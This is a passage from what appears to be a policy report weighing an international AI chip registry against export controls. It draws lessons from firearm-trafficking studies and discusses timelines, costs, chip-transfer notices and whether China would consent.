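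Two studies show how people get guns despite strict laws. *Firearm laws and the network of firearm movement among US states* found that California, which had the most gun laws of any state in 2017, received at least 100 crime guns from each of 22 other states that year. California's size accounts for some of this. *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California* found that home-made guns became much more common among the state's crime guns between 2010 and 2021, especially in San Francisco, which prohibits gun sales. Only 6 to 8 percent of the crime guns had been reported stolen, and more than before were recovered soon after a lawful purchase.

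AI chips should be easier to control than guns in some respects, because people can't make AI accelerators at home and a universal registry would leave few countries without rules. But a government could keep chip inspectors out of its country, which a gun owner cannot do to the police. The firearm studies suggest that registration combined with licensing changes where illicit goods come from, but they are not a good basis for predicting how large the effect would be for chips.

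### Speed, cost and consent

Export controls are much quicker to introduce, as the American rule of November 2026 showed. To set up a registry, states would have to negotiate it, pass laws and train inspectors. Scher and colleagues estimate that retrofitting existing chips for monitoring could take one to two years even if states were already tracking them, and that another option might take four years.

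Delaying the registry also enlarges the old stock. Two more years of growth at the recent rate would increase it from 20 million H100e to 125 million. A search that missed 1.5 percent would then miss 1.9 million H100e instead of 300,000, although the newer chips should be easier to trace.

The controls cost the government little and companies much more. Grunewald and Aird thought that about $50 million more for BIS would substantially reduce the chance of large-scale smuggling. When the US government restricted the H20 chip in April 2025, Nvidia expected a $5.5 billion charge, according to a Reuters report that CNAS cites.

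A full agreement to monitor how chips are used would cost governments and chip owners more than tracking only where the chips are. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the AI Futures Project's plan, put the initial hardware at single-digit billions of dollars and the added cost of each new data center at 0.1 to 1 percent. That would be $10 million to $100 million on a $10 billion site. These figures come from the plan's supporters, and nobody has built such a system at scale. Owners might still accept the expense if it came with the right to sell to China.

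The largest difference is that a universal registry needs China's consent and export controls do not. Belfield's allied scheme would need the consent of only a few producing states, but that makes it closer to a shared export control than to a universal registry. Astral Codex Ten argues that China might agree to joint controls because it fears the same dangers and, being behind, would benefit from an enforced tie. The second reason would disappear if China caught up.

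A single government can also drop its controls as easily as it imposed them. FDD criticised American guidance in 2026 that let firms keep operating controlled equipment they had bought without a licence. A treaty would make such reversals harder because other states would object, though any member could still leave.

Washington could reduce a future registry's largest leak without waiting for a treaty by requiring notices of chip exports and transfers, as CNAS recommended. Grunewald and Aird propose that each notice include the chip's serial number, model, end user and intended building. The United States introduced similar reports for exports of powerful computers in 1996, and Congress extended them two years later, but they are no longer in use. The notices would give treaty inspectors a dated list of exported chips to compare with governments' first declarations, so inspectors could spot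 exported chips that a government had left out. They would not show what chips China or American companies held at home.
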